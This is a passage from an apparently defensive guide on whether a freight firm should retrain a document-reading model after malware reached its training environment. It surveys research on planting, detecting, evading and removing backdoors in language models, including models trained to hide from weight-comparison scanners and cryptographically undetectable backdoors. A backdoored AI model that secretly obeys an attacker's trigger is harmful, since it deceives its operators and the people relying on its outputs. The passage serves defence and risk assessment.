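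The trigger could also be a topic or a writing style. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested whether freely generated text would reveal a model's backdoor about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 samples was related to the backdoor. The procedure was simpler than Microsoft's, with one generation setting and samples of only 30 tokens, so the result doesn't prove that the full scanner would fail. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers based on meaning when they already knew the bad behaviour. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

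*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these tests, covers roughly 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Three methods that use gradients to search for a trigger never recovered the planted one. Trying candidates one at a time worked wherever the backdoor was effective, but the researchers had added the real trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens. A firm that doesn't know the trigger can test that many single tokens, but not the roughly 3 × 10¹⁷ four-token phrases they can form. More encouragingly, poisoned models often became easier to talk into breaking their rules in general, which a tester could notice without finding the trigger.

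Microsoft's method is also harder to apply when there was malware in the training environment, because the method assumes that the model learned its backdoor from poisoned examples. If the loader edited the weights directly, there may be no examples for the model to reproduce.

An attacker who knows the scanner can also train a model to evade it. Khilar trained backdoored models with an added penalty for showing the pattern that the weight comparison detects. The comparison then failed at every penalty strength, while the backdoor still worked every time and ordinary accuracy stayed the same. Weight analysis also works best on small models and degrades significantly on large ones, according to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), which reviews a multi-year programme run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. Searching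 for the trigger was arguably more successful, but it takes much more computing. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, by zxsimon, describes a puzzle with three backdoored models of 671 billion parameters each. Simple prompting didn't work, even though contestants had the full weights.

A positive result is much more informative, but the TrojAI programme found that models can also develop "natural" trojans by learning bad shortcuts from ordinary data. The firm should therefore test any suspicious trigger on the September model too. If the trigger works there, the October malware probably isn't the cause, but the firm still has a flaw to fix.

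*BackFlush* (2026) proposes another use for an earlier checkpoint. It starts training the checkpoint and the later model on a harmless test backdoor and compares their initial errors, because a model that already has a backdoor should learn a new one more easily. The firm would first have to measure how much these errors normally differ between two clean versions of the reader.

If a scan finds a backdoor, the firm shouldn't try to train it away. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite work by Hubinger and others in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors, and one kind made them harder to detect. Even knowing where to look may not help. Khilar restored the original values of all the weights that had revealed a trigger, and the backdoor still worked 97% of the time.

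### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better scanners may not close this gap. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that some backdoors are undetectable under standard cryptographic assumptions. Their two main results differ in what the tester can see.

In the first, the tester can only send inputs and read outputs. The attacker adds a check to the model that works like a digital signature. The model gives the attacker's answer to any input carrying a valid signature and the normal answer to all others. Without the secret key, no tester with realistic computing power can find an input on which the altered model differs from the original. This works for any classifier, and further training doesn't necessarily remove the check. The freight firm also has the weights, so it can compare the reader's structure with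 that of the September model, which should expose any added layers.

The second result covers testers who have all the weights and the training data. It applies to random Fourier features, a method in which the first layer consists of fixed random numbers and training adjusts only what comes after. The attacker chooses numbers that look random but hide a secret pattern, then runs the normal training procedure unchanged. Telling these numbers from truly random ones would require solving Continuous Learning With Errors, which researchers believe is as hard as the problems behind much modern cryptography. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for simple networks with one hidden layer, based on a different hard problem.

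This second result doesn't apply to the document reader, which has many layers and was trained in October starting from known weights instead of random ones. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) identifies both as obstacles to applying the proof to pretrained models, and describes work on extending it to pretrained image classifiers.

Later work has both weakened and strengthened the original result. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that in the random-Fourier construction, someone without the key can produce misleading inputs at least as strong as the attacker's. They also describe a way to backdoor a deep network so that even a tester with unlimited computing power could barely distinguish it from one without a backdoor. This backdoor lets the attacker find very different inputs that produce almost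 the same output, which is a narrower power than choosing any answer. It requires that the network's first layer be a frozen random matrix, that its later layers neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, and that its inputs be whole numbers within a fixed range.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) describes a way to hide a backdoor in a language model using a form of program obfuscation. Bogdanov and colleagues consider the method far from practical, and note that even honestly trained models would have to contain obfuscated circuits.

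Kaneko, as reported by Khilar, argues in the defender's favour that if a model can learn to recognise a trigger from poisoned data, then the trigger must be learnable, and someone with the weights can reconstruct it. This argument doesn't apply to the impossibility results, which let the attacker construct the weights directly. A malicious library might change the loss during training, in which case Kaneko's argument offers some hope of finding the trigger, or it might rewrite the saved weights, in which case the argument doesn't apply.

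Nobody has shown that the freight firm's reader could contain a practical, provably undetectable backdoor, but a clean scan still can't prove that the reader has no backdoor.

### Why the firm can't compare digests after retraining

The firm might check a package by rebuilding it, but it can rarely check a model this way, because training usually shuffles the data and makes other random choices. Even with the same random seed, a graphics processor may add numbers in a different order in each run, which causes the same rounding differences as compilers do. In the common 32-bit format, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 if the processor adds first and 1 if it subtracts first. Each training step starts from the previous step's weights, so a tiny difference early on can grow.

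An approximate comparison isn't enough to rule out tampering. Liu and Tsai found that random tampering with up to about 0.2% of a quantized model's weights could hide among harmless differences between build environments, and that a targeted edit could evade their statistical check. The Phi-2 backdoor described earlier changed only about 0.0002% of the parameters. Two untampered training runs would normally differ far more than two untampered conversions, which would leave even more room to hide a change.

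A team can make training repeatable if it plans ahead of the first run. It has to record the random seeds, data order, library versions, type of processor and number of machines, and set the training framework to use only operations that give the same result every time. These operations can be slower, and a new processor or library version may still change the result. The October job ran without these settings, and the firm can't add them afterwards.

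Even if it could, the firm would have to repeat the whole run to check the digest, and by then it would have a clean replacement. A match would mainly help clear models already derived from the old weights and the answers the old model had given.

Goldwasser and colleagues discuss formal proofs that a provider ran the agreed training procedure, which would let someone check the training without repeating it. Producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. The checker must also make sure that the random numbers used in training were generated honestly, because the attack Goldwasser and colleagues describe changes only those numbers. One solution is for the checker to supply them.

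Spoczynski and Melara propose hardware attestation, in which the hardware certifies what software and model it is running. They list full hardware attestation as a future capability that depends on new Intel technology. It would also have limited value in this case, since the hardware could accurately report an environment that included LiteLLM 1.107.0.

Conversion is an exception, because the firm can repeat it exactly under the original conditions. If malware was present only when the firm quantized a model from clean weights, the firm can compare the digests of the old and new files, then keep the old file if they match or use the new one if they differ. Liu and Tsai found a compiler setting that gave identical output on every platform they tested with almost no loss of quality, though it isn't the default. Repeating the conversion doesn't help with the October reader, because even an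 uncompromised conversion would reproduce a backdoor already in the checkpoint.

### Comparing the costs

Since neither a scan nor a digest can clear the reader, the firm has to weigh risk against cost, as it did for its unresolved systems:

replace the model if *p* × *L* > *C*

Here *p* is the probability that someone tampered with the weights, *L* is the loss if a tampered model stays in service, and *C* is the cost of replacement. All the figures below are invented.

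The firm estimates *L* at €3,000,000, mostly from misdirected payments. Repeating the October training from the September checkpoint would take five days and cost €18,000, including tests. During those five days the firm would use the September model, whose additional mistakes would cost €1,200 a day to correct by hand, bringing the total to €24,000. The firm could instead stay on the September model until the next planned training, eight weeks away, which would cost €67,200 in corrections.

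| Choice | Payload that only steals credentials, *p* = 0.01% | Payload that could load further code, *p* = 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the October model | €300 expected loss | €60,000 expected loss |
| Retrain, using the September model meanwhile | €24,000 | €24,000 |
| Use the September model for eight weeks | €67,200 | €67,200 |

The firm should keep the model in the first case and retrain it in the second. Neither probability was measured, so the break-even point, *C* / *L*, is more useful. It is 0.8%, or one chance in 125. The 2% figure for the loader is arguably too high, since no published case shows a compromised library planting a backdoor and the October attacker seemed interested in credentials. At 0.1%, keeping the model would be cheaper. But the attacker may have been able to run any code on the training machine, and the firm has no logs to rule this out. Investigating further could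 easily cost more than €24,000, so retraining is the better choice.

A clean scan changes the probability. If the scanner finds a share *s* of the backdoors that this attacker might use, and never raises a false alarm, then:

probability after a clean scan = *p*(1 − *s*) / (1 − *ps*)

With *p* at 2% and Microsoft's 88% detection rate for fixed replies, the probability falls to about 0.24% and the expected loss to €7,300, so the firm would keep the model. If the scanner finds only 30% of the subtler backdoors that would suit a document reader, the probability is still 1.4% and the expected loss about €42,000. The scan would have to catch about 60% of them to justify keeping the model, and no published test supports that figure for this kind of backdoor.

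The cost of retraining can reverse the decision. Retraining a small classifier such as `sorter` may take only an afternoon, so the shop needn't estimate the probabilities carefully. If the freight firm had spent €2,500,000 training a large model from scratch and had no earlier checkpoint, it would probably keep the model even if *p* were 2%, and work on reducing *L*. For example, staff could confirm any change to a supplier's bank details by telephone before paying.

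The firm could also monitor the model while it runs. *SpecGuard* (2026) uses a small draft model to predict what the main model will write next. If the main model rejects unusually many of these predictions, a trigger may have changed its behaviour. This method fails if the draft model has learned the same backdoor, so the firm should use one trained before the attack. Most false alarms come from short answers, which are harder for the draft model to predict. This is a drawback for a document reader, which often answers with a single date or account number. The firm would have to set the alarm threshold using its own documents.
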